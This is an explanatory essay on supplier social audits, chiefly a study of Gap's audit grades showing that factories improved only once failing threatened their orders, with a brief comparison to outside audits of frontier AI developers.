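# Third-Party Audits With and Without Market Consequences: Evidence from Supply Chains and Its Bearing on AI Safety Audits

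## What is a third-party audit, and what can follow from its grade?

A social audit is a private inspection of a workplace against a written standard on matters such as wages, working hours and safety. Clothing brands and other retailers mostly buy from factories they do not own, and they use audits to check conditions there. Toffel, Short and Ouellet obtained the records of just one auditing firm, which covered 31,915 audits of 14,922 workplaces for 689 clients. Many audits end in a grade, which may be a pass or fail, a colour or a letter. The consequences of a bad grade range from none to the loss of a major customer, and researchers can test whether that difference changes how the factory behaves.

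An audit at a supplier of Gap Inc., the American clothing retailer, follows the usual sequence. Gap gave Amengual and Distelhorst access to ten years of its records, and their paper, *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (2020), uses them to describe the process in detail. The supplier first agrees to follow a code of conduct, which limits overtime and sets rules for employment contracts and workplace safety. Where the code differs from local law, the stricter rule applies.

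Auditors visit a factory once a year for one or two days, depending on its size. They walk through the plant to check things like fire exits and ventilation, compare contracts and payroll records with what the law requires, and interview managers and between 5 and 50 workers. Most of what they find is fairly mundane. Gap's system has more than 700 categories of violation at four levels of severity, and auditors recorded low-severity faults with exit routes 43% of the time, serious overtime violations 15% of the time and verbal abuse 4% of the time. Auditors are badly placed to see some things, such as whether workers are free to form a union.

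After the visit, the auditor returns to a regional office and enters the violations into a computer system, which calculates the factory's grade. The system starts with a full score and deducts points for each violation, based on its severity and whether an earlier audit had already found it. The final score determines the grade: green for the best factories, yellow for the middle and red for a fail. Factory managers are not allowed to lobby for a different grade.

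The audit also produces a corrective action plan, which lists the violations, the corrections each one requires and the deadlines. Gap's staff then help the factory carry out the plan. They might explain how to improve the evacuation routes or reorganise production to reduce overtime. The next audit shows how much of the plan the factory has completed.

### Who sends the auditor

Most of the auditors in that account are Gap employees, so their visits are not third-party audits. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from ISO, the international federation of national standards bodies, divides audits into the usual three kinds. In a first-party audit, a firm inspects itself, and it picks and pays the people who do it. In a second-party audit, a customer uses and pays its own staff to inspect a supplier. In a third-party audit, the inspecting body is neither the inspected firm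 nor its customer. ISO's examples are certification audits and the audits that laws and regulators require. All three kinds involve the same activity, which ISO defines, according to ANSI's *1st 2nd 3rd party audits explained*, as a systematic and documented way of gathering evidence and judging how far it meets set criteria.

Who chooses and pays a third-party auditor varies. Sedex, a membership organisation that lets suppliers share one audit with many customers, runs a widely used audit format called SMETA. Its *Minimum Requirements* (2026) allow the buyer, the supplier, the factory itself or anyone else with a legitimate interest to commission and pay for the audit. The rules of amfori (2022), an association whose members share audits of their suppliers, give one buyer per supplier the right to authorise the auditing firm and the timing. Human Rights Watch's *Obsessed with Audit Tools,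 Missing the Goal* (2022) cites an academic analysis of one large supplier to 70 brands, which found that in nearly half the cases the brand made the factory pay between $645 and $3,700 per audit, creating an obvious conflict of interest.

(A purist could object that an auditing firm on a buyer's payroll is acting for the buyer, and so is not much of a third party. The literature on labour standards generally calls such audits third-party anyway.)

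The visit is much like Gap's. For a factory with 300 workers, Sedex requires at least two auditor-days and interviews with 26 workers. It suggests interviewing six of them alone, for at least 15 minutes each, and the rest in groups of five. The auditor also checks at least three months of 26 workers' pay and hours records, including the peak season. At a closing meeting, the auditor and a factory representative sign the corrective action plan, and managers can note on the plan any findings they dispute. Deadlines mostly start at 30 days, but those for wages and hours start at 60 to 90 days because an auditor needs that many days of new records to verify a change.

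The larger difference between SMETA and amfori audits is that only amfori gives an overall grade. SMETA auditors must explain to nervous managers that they cannot "fail". In an amfori audit, the auditor answers a long questionnaire with yes, no or partially, and amfori's computer system converts the answers into a grade from A to E, which the auditor does not know at the closing meeting.

Much of the best evidence on the effects of grades comes from second-party audits, in which a buyer inspects factories with its own staff, and above all from Gap's. (In some of Gap's factories the inspectors came from Better Work, a programme of the International Labour Organization and the International Finance Corporation, and those audits do count as third-party.) In a second-party audit, the company that places the orders receives the grade directly. An outside auditing firm can only give its findings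 to whoever paid for the audit, which may be the factory. Gap's records are therefore good evidence of what happens after a grade, but weaker evidence of how much to trust a grade from an outside firm.

### What can follow from a bad grade

No auditor can force a factory to repair anything, as Human Rights Watch stresses. Whatever follows an audit depends on the factory, its buyers, the public or a government. The possibilities run roughly from mild to severe:

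| Consequence | What happens |
|---|---|
| None | The audit report goes into a file and nobody acts on it. |
| Private notice | The buyer tells the factory that it has fallen short. Nobody outside learns of it. |
| Practical help | The buyer's staff, or consultants, help the factory carry out its corrective action plan. |
| Publication | The grade or the findings become public, and customers, unions and journalists can respond. |
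| Fewer orders | The buyer moves some of its business to other factories. |
| Termination | The buyer ends the relationship. |
| Legal penalty | A government fines the firm, blocks its goods or closes the site. |

Market consequences are changes in business that follow from the grade. They can be penalties, such as fewer orders or termination, or rewards, such as more orders for factories that do well.

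The table includes "None" because some audits lead to no action. One auditor told Human Rights Watch about meeting someone from a brand a year after auditing a factory for it, and realising that the brand had not read the report. Suppliers' audit reports are usually not published. The place of publication in the table is also debatable, because bad publicity can hurt a famous brand more than a cancelled order hurts a factory, but may barely affect a factory that shoppers have never heard of. Practical help is not a punishment, but the table includes it because it is one of the main things buyers do when a supplier fails.

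Real programmes combine several of these, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of any one. Until mid-2016, a factory that failed Gap's audit received private notice and practical help. After that, the help continued, but Gap's sourcing department, which places the orders, also warned failing factories that they could lose Gap's business if they kept failing. Comparing the two periods can therefore show the effect of adding a threat to help, but not the effect of a threat alone. About a year after the warnings began, Gap also started inspecting some failing factories more often, re-auditing them after six months instead of twelve.

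amfori's programme has the same problem in another form. A factory with a C, D or E must write an improvement plan within 60 days, and a follow-up audit comes between two and twelve months after the first. Meanwhile every amfori member with a link to that factory on the association's platform can see the result. If the factory then improves, the cause might be the plan, the prospect of a second visit, or worry about what those other buyers will do. If one of them quietly orders less next season, the factory may never learn whether the grade was the reason.

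### Why buyers began to audit their suppliers

Private regulation, in which companies set standards for their suppliers and enforce them without the state, grew largely out of the anti-sweatshop campaigns of the 1990s. Elliott and Freeman (2004) trace its origins in *White Hats or Don Quixotes*. Levi's adopted the first code of conduct on sweatshop issues after allegations about its suppliers in Saipan. Wal-Mart followed after campaigners linked its products to child labour in Bangladesh. Nike at first denied any responsibility for its suppliers' factories, but changed course under sustained criticism.

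Elliott and Freeman explain why these companies gave way with evidence that consumers would punish bad conditions more than they would reward good ones. In a small American survey from 1999, nearly two-thirds of respondents said they would not buy a T-shirt made under poor conditions at any price, but respondents said they would pay on average only $1.83 extra for assurance that a $10 shirt came from a good factory. A brand therefore stands to lose more from a scandal than it would gain from a clean record, which fits the observation that firms rarely adopted labour standards until bad publicity forced them to. Elliott and Freeman note that nobody had yet tested these survey answers systematically with real purchases.

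Production had also moved to countries whose governments often did not enforce their own labour laws, so companies turned to private inspections to supplement the public ones. By 2008, according to a KPMG survey that Amengual and Distelhorst cite, over 90% of the 250 largest global corporations had a supplier code. Toffel and colleagues found that these codes are most effective in countries that have made binding legal commitments to protect workers and that have a free press and active non-governmental organisations. The codes are less effective in the countries where the gap in public enforcement is widest.

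There is reason to doubt that audits do much by default, because buyers adopted them to protect their reputations, and a programme can satisfy critics at home without changing anything in the factory. *Checking Boxes Cheating Workers* (2025), a report by the campaign group Partners for Dignity & Rights, recounts how auditors approved a factory in Pakistan where a fire then killed more than 250 people. The group also complains that companies still rely on audits everywhere, and more sympathetic observers agree that they do. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that no alternative has reached significant scale, and concludes that it remains essential to find out how buyers can get more from the existing system.

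### Two accounts of why factories break the rules

Which consequence should work depends on why factories violate standards. Amengual and Distelhorst describe two competing explanations, both from older research on how governments regulate firms.

One explanation for violations is that firms lack the knowledge or organisation to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) blamed many violations on "ignorance, incompetence, inattention, and internal conflict". Cutting overtime, for example, can mean replanning a whole production line, and a manager who has never done that will not learn how from a red grade. If so, the buyer should act more like a consultant than like the police. Threats may even backfire, because managers who resent them stop sharing the information an adviser needs.

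On the other account, firms are what Kagan and Scholz in 1984 called "amoral calculators", which break a rule because they correctly judge that complying would cost more. Such a supplier promises to follow the code, wins the order and then breaks its promise. Buyers often press for lower prices while demanding better conditions, and Nike found that its own purchasing practices were leading factories to break its overtime limits. A supplier in that position can reasonably conclude that the code is a formality, and free advice gives it little reason to change its mind.

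Researchers leaned towards the first account for years. In *Virtue out of necessity* (2009), Locke, Amengual and Mangla studied a large apparel company and its suppliers, and argued that compliance programmes built on audits rest on mistaken assumptions about the power of multinational companies and about what audit information does. Locke first thought such programmes only needed better design or more money, but he told MIT News that he came to see that "just checking on factories and threatening them doesn't work". Amengual later co-wrote the Gap study, which tests the two accounts.

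Both accounts can be true of the same factory, which might block a fire exit out of carelessness and underpay overtime on purpose. A threat could also make help more useful by giving managers a reason to take the advice seriously. But the accounts predict different results when help comes without a threat. If the main problem is ignorance, factories should still improve, whereas if it is calculation, they should mostly stay as they are.

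### The same question for AI developers

Outside assessors now also examine frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. People disagree about whether a bad finding should remain private advice to the developer, become public, or give a regulator grounds to delay or block a release. These options correspond to rungs in the table above. Factories have faced most of them for decades, so their record is useful, though the comparison is imperfect. A garment factory can lose a large share of its income when one buyer leaves, but an AI developer does not depend on orders from its regulator, so a threat that changes a factory's behavior may have no equivalent for the developer.

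## Does a failing grade change a factory if no orders depend on it?

A failing grade does not seem to have changed factories supplying Gap when no orders depended on it. Before mid-2016, failing brought only notice and extra help, and factories that narrowly failed did no better at the next audit than those that narrowly passed. After Gap added the threat of lost business, a failing grade led to a much better score at the next audit.

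Amengual and Distelhorst first reported this in their 2020 working paper. The journal version, Amengual and Distelhorst's *Cooperation and punishment in managing social performance* (2025), keeps the main result and adds a test of how competition between suppliers affects it. The data cover 1,366 factories in 33 countries between 2010 and 2019. The two researchers paired each audit, which decided whether a factory passed or failed, with the next one, usually about eleven months later, which showed whether anything had improved. They also held 22 interviews with managers at Gap's San Francisco headquarters and its Hong Kong office to find out what actually happened to factories after a failing grade. (Gap supplied the data but did not pay for the research. It could check the paper for confidential information and could have asked to stay anonymous, but it had no control over the conclusions.)

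### What Gap changed in mid-2016

Under the older policy, Gap's compliance staff contacted factories that failed more often, put extra effort into their corrective action plans, and tried to help them address the causes of their violations. Gap hardly ever dropped a factory over labour conditions. Between 2010 and 2015, factories that failed were about as likely to leave Gap's supply chain within a year as factories that passed.

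Rana Plaza, an export factory in Bangladesh, collapsed in 2013, killing more than a thousand people, and campaigners stepped up their pressure on clothing companies. A new team later took over Gap's supplier programme and decided to penalise factories that repeatedly failed audits.

When a factory failed an audit, Gap's system automatically notified the compliance staff and the sourcing managers who bought from that factory. The sourcing managers then told the factory to pass the next audit or risk losing the contract. Senior sourcing managers began to attend meetings with failing factories, and junior managers, who were in touch with the factories more often, repeated the warning in conversation and at quarterly reviews. Managers described an informal "two strikes" rule, under which a factory that failed once normally got at least one more audit to put things right.

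Gap carried out the threat often enough for suppliers to take it seriously. According to Rotman Insights Hub's *Good intentions don't fix compliance violations — but consequences can*, a summary of the research from Distelhorst's business school, Gap stopped working with more than 40% of the factories that failed two audits in a row in 2017 and 2018.

The later policy therefore added more than a warning. Failing factories also got the attention of the people who placed the orders, and some factory managers may have seen other suppliers lose Gap's business. Amengual and Distelhorst estimate the combined effect of all three, for which "the threat" is shorthand.

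### Two factories a point apart

The effect of a failing grade is hard to measure. Factories that failed had worse conditions to begin with than factories that passed, so any later difference between the two groups could have other causes. Following only the failing factories over time can also mislead, because of regression to the mean. Part of any very bad score is bad luck, so a factory that does unusually badly one year will tend to do better the next, whatever its buyer does.

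Amengual and Distelhorst used a regression discontinuity design, which avoids both problems. The method needs a score, a cutoff, and a treatment that depends on which side of the cutoff the score falls (Cattaneo, Idrobo and Titiunik, *A Practical Introduction to Regression Discontinuity Designs*, 2019), and Gap's audits have all three.

The researchers rescaled the scores so that the pass mark is zero. Suppose two similar factories score −1 and +1, and the only real difference between them is that a worker at the first left some boxes in front of an emergency exit on the day of the audit. Gap still rates the first factory red and the second yellow, and only the first gets the bad news, the extra help and (after mid-2016) the warning about its orders. If the first factory scores 12 at the next audit and the second scores 4, the grade may well have caused the difference.

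One pair of factories would prove little, because a single score can move for all sorts of reasons. The actual estimate uses hundreds of audits and works like this:

1. Choose a window around the pass mark and ignore the audits outside it. An algorithm picks the width. For 2010–2014 it chose 8.1 points on either side, which left 1,164 audits.
2. For the factories that failed, plot the next score against the current one and fit a straight line, giving the most weight to the factories closest to the pass mark.
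3. Fit another line in the same way for the factories that passed.
4. Extend both lines to the pass mark and measure the vertical gap between them.

In symbols, if $X$ is a factory's score at the current audit, $Y$ its score at the next one and $c$ the pass mark, the effect of failing is

$$\tau = \lim_{x \uparrow c} E[Y \mid X = x] \; - \; \lim_{x \downarrow c} E[Y \mid X = x]$$

which is the average next score of factories that only just failed, minus the average next score of factories that only just passed.

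This comparison is valid only if the average next score would change smoothly across the pass mark had Gap treated every factory alike. Any jump in the real data must then come from the grade and from what Gap did because of it. Regression to the mean does not bias the comparison, because factories one point below and one point above the pass mark have had about the same luck.

### Could a factory aim for the pass mark?

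The condition would fail if factories could control their scores precisely. If some managers knew exactly how much to fix to reach +1 and did no more, the factories just above the mark would have unusually shrewd managers, and comparing them with the factories just below it would be unfair.

Managers can make a good score more likely, but they would struggle to hit a particular number. A power cut or a late fabric delivery can push a factory over its overtime limit in a week when it would otherwise have complied. Auditors choose workers to interview more or less at random, often by walking along the production line. Managers also cannot know in advance which pay records the auditors will sample, so even a manager who could decide exactly how many violations to commit would not know how many the auditors would find.

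The manager would also have to calculate the score without the formula, which Gap keeps confidential to discourage gaming, according to Rotman Insights Hub. The computer calculates the score only after the visit, so an auditor who wanted to spare a factory could perhaps leave out a violation, but would have to guess whether that was enough.

If factories or auditors were raising scores just enough to pass, there should be a bulge of audits just above the pass mark and a dip just below it. Amengual and Distelhorst looked for this pattern in each period and did not find it. They also compared the factories just above the mark with those just below it. For the period after mid-2016, they made about two dozen comparisons, including the number of workers, the volume of orders and the length of the relationship with Gap, and found one clear difference. Factories that just failed had their next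 audit about two months sooner, because Gap scheduled it earlier. In the 2010–2014 data, Vietnamese factories were slightly more common just above the mark. With this many comparisons, one or two such differences will usually turn up by chance.

### The results with and without the threat

Gap changed its scoring formula in 2015, which complicates the comparison. The old formula had two levels of severity and gave extra points for outside certificates. The new one has four levels, gives no extra points and treats repeat violations differently. The researchers therefore split the years before the threat in two. These are the working paper's main estimates:

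| Period | What followed a failing grade | Audits in the window | Effect on the next score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014, old formula | Notice and extra help | 1,164 | −1.17 points | −4.0 to 1.6 |
| 2015 to mid-2016, new formula | Notice and extra help | 172 | −2.23 points | −19.6 to 15.1 |
| Mid-2016 to 2019, new formula | Notice, extra help and the threat | 275 | +11.6 points | 2.8 to 20.4 |

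(A 95% confidence interval is, roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well.)

For 2010–2014, the estimated effect of a failing grade is close to zero and fairly precise. Even the top of the interval, 1.6 points, is only about a seventh of the standard deviation of scores across factories. A failing grade may have helped a little or done slight harm in those years, but a large benefit is very unlikely.

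After mid-2016, failing raised a factory's next score by 11.6 points, or 0.8 standard deviations, and made it 22 percentage points more likely to pass its next audit. The 2025 article also gives 22 percentage points, though Rotman Insights Hub writes "22 per cent more likely". Three other ways of choosing the width of the window gave similar estimates of the effect on scores, between 10.6 and 12.3 points, though the lowest of the intervals starts at 0.7. In a much cruder comparison, the share of failing factories that passed their next audit rose from 64% between 2015 and the start of the threat to 85% afterwards.

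The middle row of the table is weak evidence because it contains few audits, and its interval is wide enough to easily include an effect of 11.6 points. This matters because the row should be the best comparison, since it covers the months just before the threat under the same scoring formula. The middle and bottom rows differ by about 14 points, with a standard error of about 10 if the two estimates are independent, which is not enough to rule out chance.

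The case that the threat mattered therefore depends mostly on the 2010–2014 data, which are plentiful but use the old formula. Converting both results to standard deviations makes them roughly comparable. The interval for 2010–2014 then runs from about −0.3 to 0.14, and the interval after mid-2016 starts at just under 0.2, so the two are separated by a small gap. This is decent evidence for a real change, but it is weaker than it would seem from the headline result of no effect before and a large effect after.

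### Could something else explain the jump?

The early re-audits of some failing factories are one possible culprit. If Gap timed those visits for the moment when a factory had finished its repairs, the resulting scores would no longer be partly a matter of luck, and the comparison at the pass mark would break down. Amengual and Distelhorst therefore used only each factory's first audit after mid-2016 to decide whether it had passed or failed. (Using all the audits gives a larger and more precise effect.)

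The remaining possible explanation is the shorter wait before the next audit, since a factory may be able to behave well for six months but not for twelve. In Gap's records, however, factories generally score higher after a longer wait, probably because they have more time for repairs, so the shorter wait should have slightly lowered the failing factories' scores. When the researchers left out failing factories whose next audit came within nine months, the estimates ranged from 9.7 to 12.9 points, close to the original. The smaller sample made them less certain, and the interval for the 9.7-point estimate runs from −0.7 to 20.2. The check is also somewhat rough, because it removes only failing factories, and those Gap chose to revisit early may not have been typical.

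The remaining factories could also have looked better on average without any of them improving, if Gap's managers could tell which failing factories would never comply and dropped them before the next audit. In that case, factories just below the pass mark should have disappeared from the records more often than factories just above it. The estimated difference is a negligible 2 percentage points, which fits the two-strikes rule, since Gap normally waited for a second failure before dropping a factory. But the interval extends to about 20 points in either direction, so some selective dropping could have gone unnoticed.

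### The check on independent audits

The jump in the data could also come from a change in the auditors rather than the factories. Most of the auditors worked for Gap, and once a second failure could end a contract, they may have become more lenient towards factories that had already failed once.

Better Work, the independent programme, carried out about a tenth of the audits under the old formula and a fifth under the new one. Two officials from the International Labour Organization visit each factory once a year without warning, at a time unrelated to its last score. They do not help the factory improve, and they generally do not know how buyers such as Gap turn their findings into grades, so they had little reason to favour a factory that Gap had threatened.

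Amengual and Distelhorst found the same pattern when they used only Better Work's audits. The effect of failing was −4.3 points for 2010–2014 (interval −14.8 to 6.2) and +29.3 points after the threat (interval 5.5 to 53.1).

The second figure comes from 38 audits. Other windows used between 26 and 40 audits and gave estimates from 25.7 to 29.8 points, all statistically significant. But an effect of 29 points would be nearly two standard deviations, which is hard to believe, and statistically significant estimates from small samples tend to be too large. The factories on either side of the pass mark were also less alike than in the full data. In the earlier period, for example, those that just failed had worked with Gap for about six years less than those that just passed.

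So the Better Work audits provide little evidence about the size of the effect. But they make it less likely that the whole effect came from lenient auditors at Gap, because auditors with no stake in Gap's contracts also found an improvement.

### Which factories responded

If fear of losing Gap's business caused the improvement, the factories with the most to lose should have improved most. How long a factory had supplied Gap is a rough measure of what it had to lose, because over the years a factory fits its planning to a buyer's systems, earns better margins and would find the buyer harder to replace.

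After mid-2016, the median supplier relationship was six years old, and the researchers split the factories at that point. Among newer suppliers, failing raised the next score by an estimated 3.8 points (interval −10.8 to 18.4), so there was no clear effect. Among older suppliers, the estimate was 25.9 points (interval 9.6 to 42.3). The difference between the two groups is of borderline statistical significance.

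Each group has fewer than 90 audits in its window, which is a reason for caution about treating this as the most informative result in the study.

Older suppliers are also the only group in which the researchers found slightly too many audits just above the pass mark. Auditors would produce this pattern if they nudged failing scores up to a pass, and a factory with a long history at Gap might well have a sympathetic auditor. The 26-point figure is therefore less reliable than the overall figure of 11.6.

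Before the threat, the length of the relationship made no difference. For 2010–2014, the estimated effect of a failing grade was −0.4 points for factories that had supplied Gap for less than four and a half years and −1.6 for the rest, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Factories that sold a lot to Gap did not respond to a failing grade in those years either. These results count against the hypothesis, which Amengual and Distelhorst tested separately, that help works without penalties when relationships are long and trusting.

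The 2025 article also reports that failing suppliers improved most when they faced many rivals within their product category, which makes sense if a factory is easier to replace when plenty of others make the same kind of garment. Strong competition and a long relationship could both give a supplier reason to worry about losing Gap's orders. Competition makes the loss more likely, and a long relationship makes it more harmful, even if it also makes the supplier more settled.

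### What the near-zero result means

In the 2010–2014 data, failing an audit rather than passing it had no detectable effect. Failing brought a red label instead of a yellow one, and more help from Gap. The study did not test whether audits and advice achieve anything, because every factory was audited and received a corrective action plan and some technical help, whether it passed or failed.

If the yearly visit alone persuaded every supplier to keep its fire exits clear, factories at −1 and +1 would both benefit, and their next scores would be about the same. The estimate would then be zero even though the audits were doing a lot of good. Gap's first inspection of a new supplier probably also kept out many of the worst factories, and these never appear in the data. Measuring the effect of auditing itself would require similar factories that nobody audited.

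The threat may also have affected factories that passed. A factory that scored +1 in 2017 might have heard what happened to a neighbour that failed and repaired its exits as a precaution. That would raise scores on the passing side and shrink the jump at the pass mark, so the 11.6 points could understate the new policy's effect on Gap's suppliers as a whole.

The results suggest that factories, at least those near the pass mark, break the rules more out of calculation than ignorance, since extra help alone brought no visible improvement. But nobody measured how much more help a factory at −1 received than one at +1. If the difference was only a few phone calls, it was unlikely to show up in the scores. Help also continued after 2016, so the threat may have worked partly by persuading managers to use advice they had previously ignored.

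Gap evidently had some leverage over its suppliers but did not use it for most of the period. These results are harder to reconcile with Locke's more pessimistic view in 2013 that it was "not at all clear that global buyers have the ability or leverage" to make their suppliers improve working conditions.

### How far the result carries

The estimates apply to factories at the pass mark. *Regression Discontinuity Designs* (2021) defines the effect as an average for cases whose score equals the cutoff. Some of Gap's suppliers scored 60 points below the pass mark. Such a factory might feel more threatened and try much harder, or it might decide that passing is impossible and start looking for another customer. Amengual and Distelhorst say they cannot tell which is more likely. This matters because buyers should worry most about the worst factories.

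The comparison between periods is weaker evidence than the comparison within each period. Chance largely decided which factories near the pass mark failed, but new managers introduced the policy because they wanted better results, and they may have improved other things at the same time. The people Amengual and Distelhorst interviewed said that the threat was the only major change to the consequences of a failing grade. They were in a good position to know, although some presumably had an interest in the new policy looking like a success.

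The researchers considered two other explanations. Gap had been concentrating its orders on fewer suppliers, which could have made each of them more anxious to keep its business. But the suppliers with the largest orders and the longest relationships had not responded to failing grades before the threat, so concentration alone does not seem to explain the result. Changes after Rana Plaza could also have made factories more responsive, but these were mostly in Bangladesh, and the result held when the researchers excluded all factories there.

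Gap may not be a typical buyer. It often buys more than a third of a supplier's estimated output, and half of its suppliers had worked with it for over six years. Among garment exporters in Bangladesh, by contrast, the average relationship with a buyer lasts about two years. A small brand that buys 3% of a factory's output could send the same warning without getting the factory to change. Gap's newer suppliers showed no clear response, which suggests that even its threat may not have worked on every supplier.

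Finally, an audit score records what auditors find, which is not quite the same as the conditions workers face. A manager who might lose a contract has a reason to fix violations, but also more reason to hide them. Better Work's unannounced visits make hiding them harder, and the improvement in its audits is reassuring, but there were only 38 of them. Violations that auditors rarely detect, such as interference with unions, could have stayed the same or got worse without affecting the result.

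### What the factories left unrepaired

Even with the threat, failing factories did not come close to full compliance. After mid-2016, the working paper counts an average of 21.6 violations in a failed audit and 16.3 in the next one:

| Severity | Failed audit | Next audit |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 13.5 | 9.8 |
| Medium | 3.3 | 2.4 |
| High | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| Highest | 0.8 | 0.2 |

These are plain averages before and after, so they include regression to the mean. Some of the factories failed because of a bad week, and their violations would have fallen anyway. The effect of the threat on the number of violations is probably smaller than it appears in the table.

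The most severe violations fell by about three-quarters, and the low-severity ones by just over a quarter. According to Rotman Insights Hub, the factories that improved most concentrated on serious problems such as unpaid benefits, unpaid overtime and blocked exits. Fixing these first is good for workers, but they also take the most points off a factory's score, so a manager who cared only about passing would have chosen the same ones. Amengual and Distelhorst suspect that suppliers will stop improving once they are safe from the penalty, in which case Gap would have to keep raising the pass mark to get more improvement.

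Gap has kept the loss of orders as a penalty. Gap Inc.'s *Assessment and Remediation* says the company may halt orders or leave a supplier that does not resolve serious violations, and that it tries to direct more business to the best factories. Its compliance statement, *California Transparency in Supply Chains Act, UK Modern Slavery Act* (2026), reports that the share of factories rated red fell from 16% in 2016 to 1% at the end of 2025. Much of the fall came early, since Gap Inc.'s *Global Sustainability Report 2017* (2018) already showed 95% of factories rated yellow or green.

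The timing fits the study well, but the trend is poor evidence about the threat. Gap bought from about 800 vendors with factories in about 50 countries in 2017, and from about 200 vendors with factories in about 30 countries in 2025. A company that drops most of its vendors can end up with very few failing factories even if no factory improved, and the workers in the factories it left may be no better off.

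## When does the threat of losing a buyer work, and do buyers act on it?

A threat to stop buying should change a factory's behaviour if the factory believes it and losing the buyer would cost more than the repairs. Gap's threat seems to have met both conditions among suppliers that had sold to Gap for years or faced many rivals, but newer suppliers showed no clear response. Many buyers have less leverage than Gap, and some do not use the leverage they have. Two studies that compare audit results with orders suggest that buyers drop some of the worst factories but give few or no extra orders to factories that improve.

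### What makes a factory depend on a buyer

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, argued that power belongs to a relationship and not to a person or group, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without adding over whom. He defined A's power over B as the amount of resistance A could overcome in B, and set it equal to B's dependence on A:

$$P_{ab} = D_{ba}$$

B depends more on A the more B wants what A controls and the harder it is to get elsewhere, taking into account the cost of switching.

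The same brand can have a lot of power over one supplier and almost none over another. How much a garment factory wants a particular buyer's orders depends mainly on the share of its output that the buyer takes and how long it expects the business to last. How easily it could replace those orders depends on the time and money needed to find another customer, who may want an audit and months of samples before ordering in bulk.

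The buyer depends on the factory too. If several rivals can make the same jacket at the same price, the buyer loses little by leaving, and the factory knows it. If only one factory can make the jacket, a buyer who left would have no jackets to sell, so the threat is hard to believe. Gulati and Sytch (2007), who study relations between companies, use Emerson's concept of joint dependence, the sum of what the two sides need from each other. When joint dependence is high, the factory has a lot to lose, but the buyer will also be reluctant to leave.

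Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) describes two ways a dissatisfied customer can respond. The customer can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or complain and try to get things changed, which he called voice. Complaints carry more weight when the customer could leave, but a customer who can leave very easily may not bother to complain. A factory can ignore a buyer's advice about fire exits if the buyer cannot leave, and a buyer that changes factories every season has little reason to give such advice.

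A factory threatened with losing a buyer can do things other than make repairs. In Emerson's scheme, the weaker side can restore the balance by wanting less of what the stronger side offers, finding it elsewhere, making itself more valuable to the stronger side, or joining with others so that the stronger side has no alternative. For a factory, the obvious choice is to look for other customers, so a warning about lost orders could lead a manager to spend money on sales instead of repairs.

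American fashion companies' leverage over their suppliers may be changing. FashionUnited's *US fashion industry poised for sourcing consolidation and AI integration, study finds* describes a 2026 survey of about 30 companies, in which nearly half planned to cut suppliers and only 26% planned to add any, down from 41%. The suppliers that remain will probably sell more to each buyer, and will have seen other factories lose their contracts. But a buyer with fewer suppliers will find each one harder to replace, so its leverage could rise or fall.

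### When do repairs pay?

Becker (1968), an economist, treated crime as an ordinary choice. In his model, a person breaks a rule if the expected benefit is greater than what they could get by spending their time on something else, and the expected benefit falls as punishment becomes likelier or harsher. The same reasoning gives a simple condition for a factory that has just failed an audit. Repairs pay when

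$$f \times t \times V > c$$

where $f$ is the chance of failing again without the repairs, $t$ is the chance that the buyer then drops the factory, $V$ is what the factory would lose, and $c$ is the cost of the repairs. The left-hand side is the expected loss from doing nothing.

In the three invented cases below, the factory has a 50% chance of failing again without repairs ($f = 0.5$), and the repairs cost $100,000.

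| Buyer | $t$ | $V$ | Expected loss | Does the factory repair? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, often drops factories that fail again | 0.4 | $1 million | $200,000 | Yes |
| Large, rarely drops them | 0.05 | $1 million | $25,000 | No |
| Small, often drops them | 0.4 | $100,000 | $20,000 | No |

The large buyer gets its repairs as long as $t$ is above 0.2. The small buyer cannot get repairs by being tougher, because even if it dropped every factory that failed twice, a factory's expected loss would be only $50,000. It would have to act together with other buyers or pay for some of the repairs.

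Practical help lowers $c$, so a weaker threat can be enough. Suppose the large buyer that rarely drops anyone sends an engineer, who finds a way to do the repairs for $20,000. The expected loss of $25,000 now exceeds the cost of the repairs. Without a threat, the engineer's help would lead to repairs only if they paid for themselves. This would fit Gap's experience before and after mid-2016.

$V$ is the profit the factory would lose, which is much less than the value of the orders. At a profit margin of 2%, a factory would need $50 million of future orders to have $1 million at stake. It could lose more than its margin if it had to keep paying for idle machines, and less if it quickly found another customer. The loss also depends on how long the factory expects to keep the buyer. A factory that earns $200,000 a year in profit from a buyer has $1 million to lose if it expects the buyer to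 stay for five years, but only $100,000 if it expects the buyer to leave in six months.

Similarly, $t$ should include only the extra risk that comes from failing. If a buyer is just as likely to drop factories that pass, because it keeps looking for lower prices, then a failing factory gains nothing by passing. Repairs also do not guarantee a pass. If they reduce the chance of failing from 50% to 20%, $f$ is the difference, 0.3.

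Managers may also not weigh risks by their expected value. In Becker's model, people who dislike risk respond more to a harsher punishment than to an equal percentage increase in its probability, and people who like risk do the opposite. Factory managers may be either type. Either way, a manager has to guess $t$, presumably from what the buyer did to other factories. A manager who looked at Gap's record of dropping factories in 2017 and 2018 would guess about 0.4, whereas a sensible guess before the threat was close to zero.

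### A buyer that dropped the worst factories but did not reward improvement

Amengual, Distelhorst and Tobin (2019), in *Global Purchasing as Labor Regulation*, obtained the audit records and order book of a North American sportswear and equipment company they call Active Inc. Active is much smaller than Gap, buying from about 70 factories at a time and selling $350 million of goods a year, and it has a good reputation on labour standards. Third parties audit factories before Active starts buying from them and at least every 18 months afterwards. The researchers hand-coded 1,940 violations from several hundred corrective action plans and compared them with all 6,403 orders that Active placed between January 2012 and June 2015.

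The study sorts a buyer's options into a pyramid, an idea from Ayres and Braithwaite, with persuasion and advice at the bottom, changes in the size of orders in the middle, and termination at the top. Active used persuasion constantly and termination occasionally, but it did not adjust orders to reward or punish factories. This gap is the "missing middle" of the study's subtitle.

One supplier, which the researchers call Factory 2, saw its orders fall even as it corrected its violations. In spring 2012 it had 13 open violations, nearly double the average, and $2.1 million in orders. Active's compliance staff worked with its managers for two years, and by mid-2014 the factory had corrected every violation from its previous audit. That season it received $1.5 million in orders, its lowest total.

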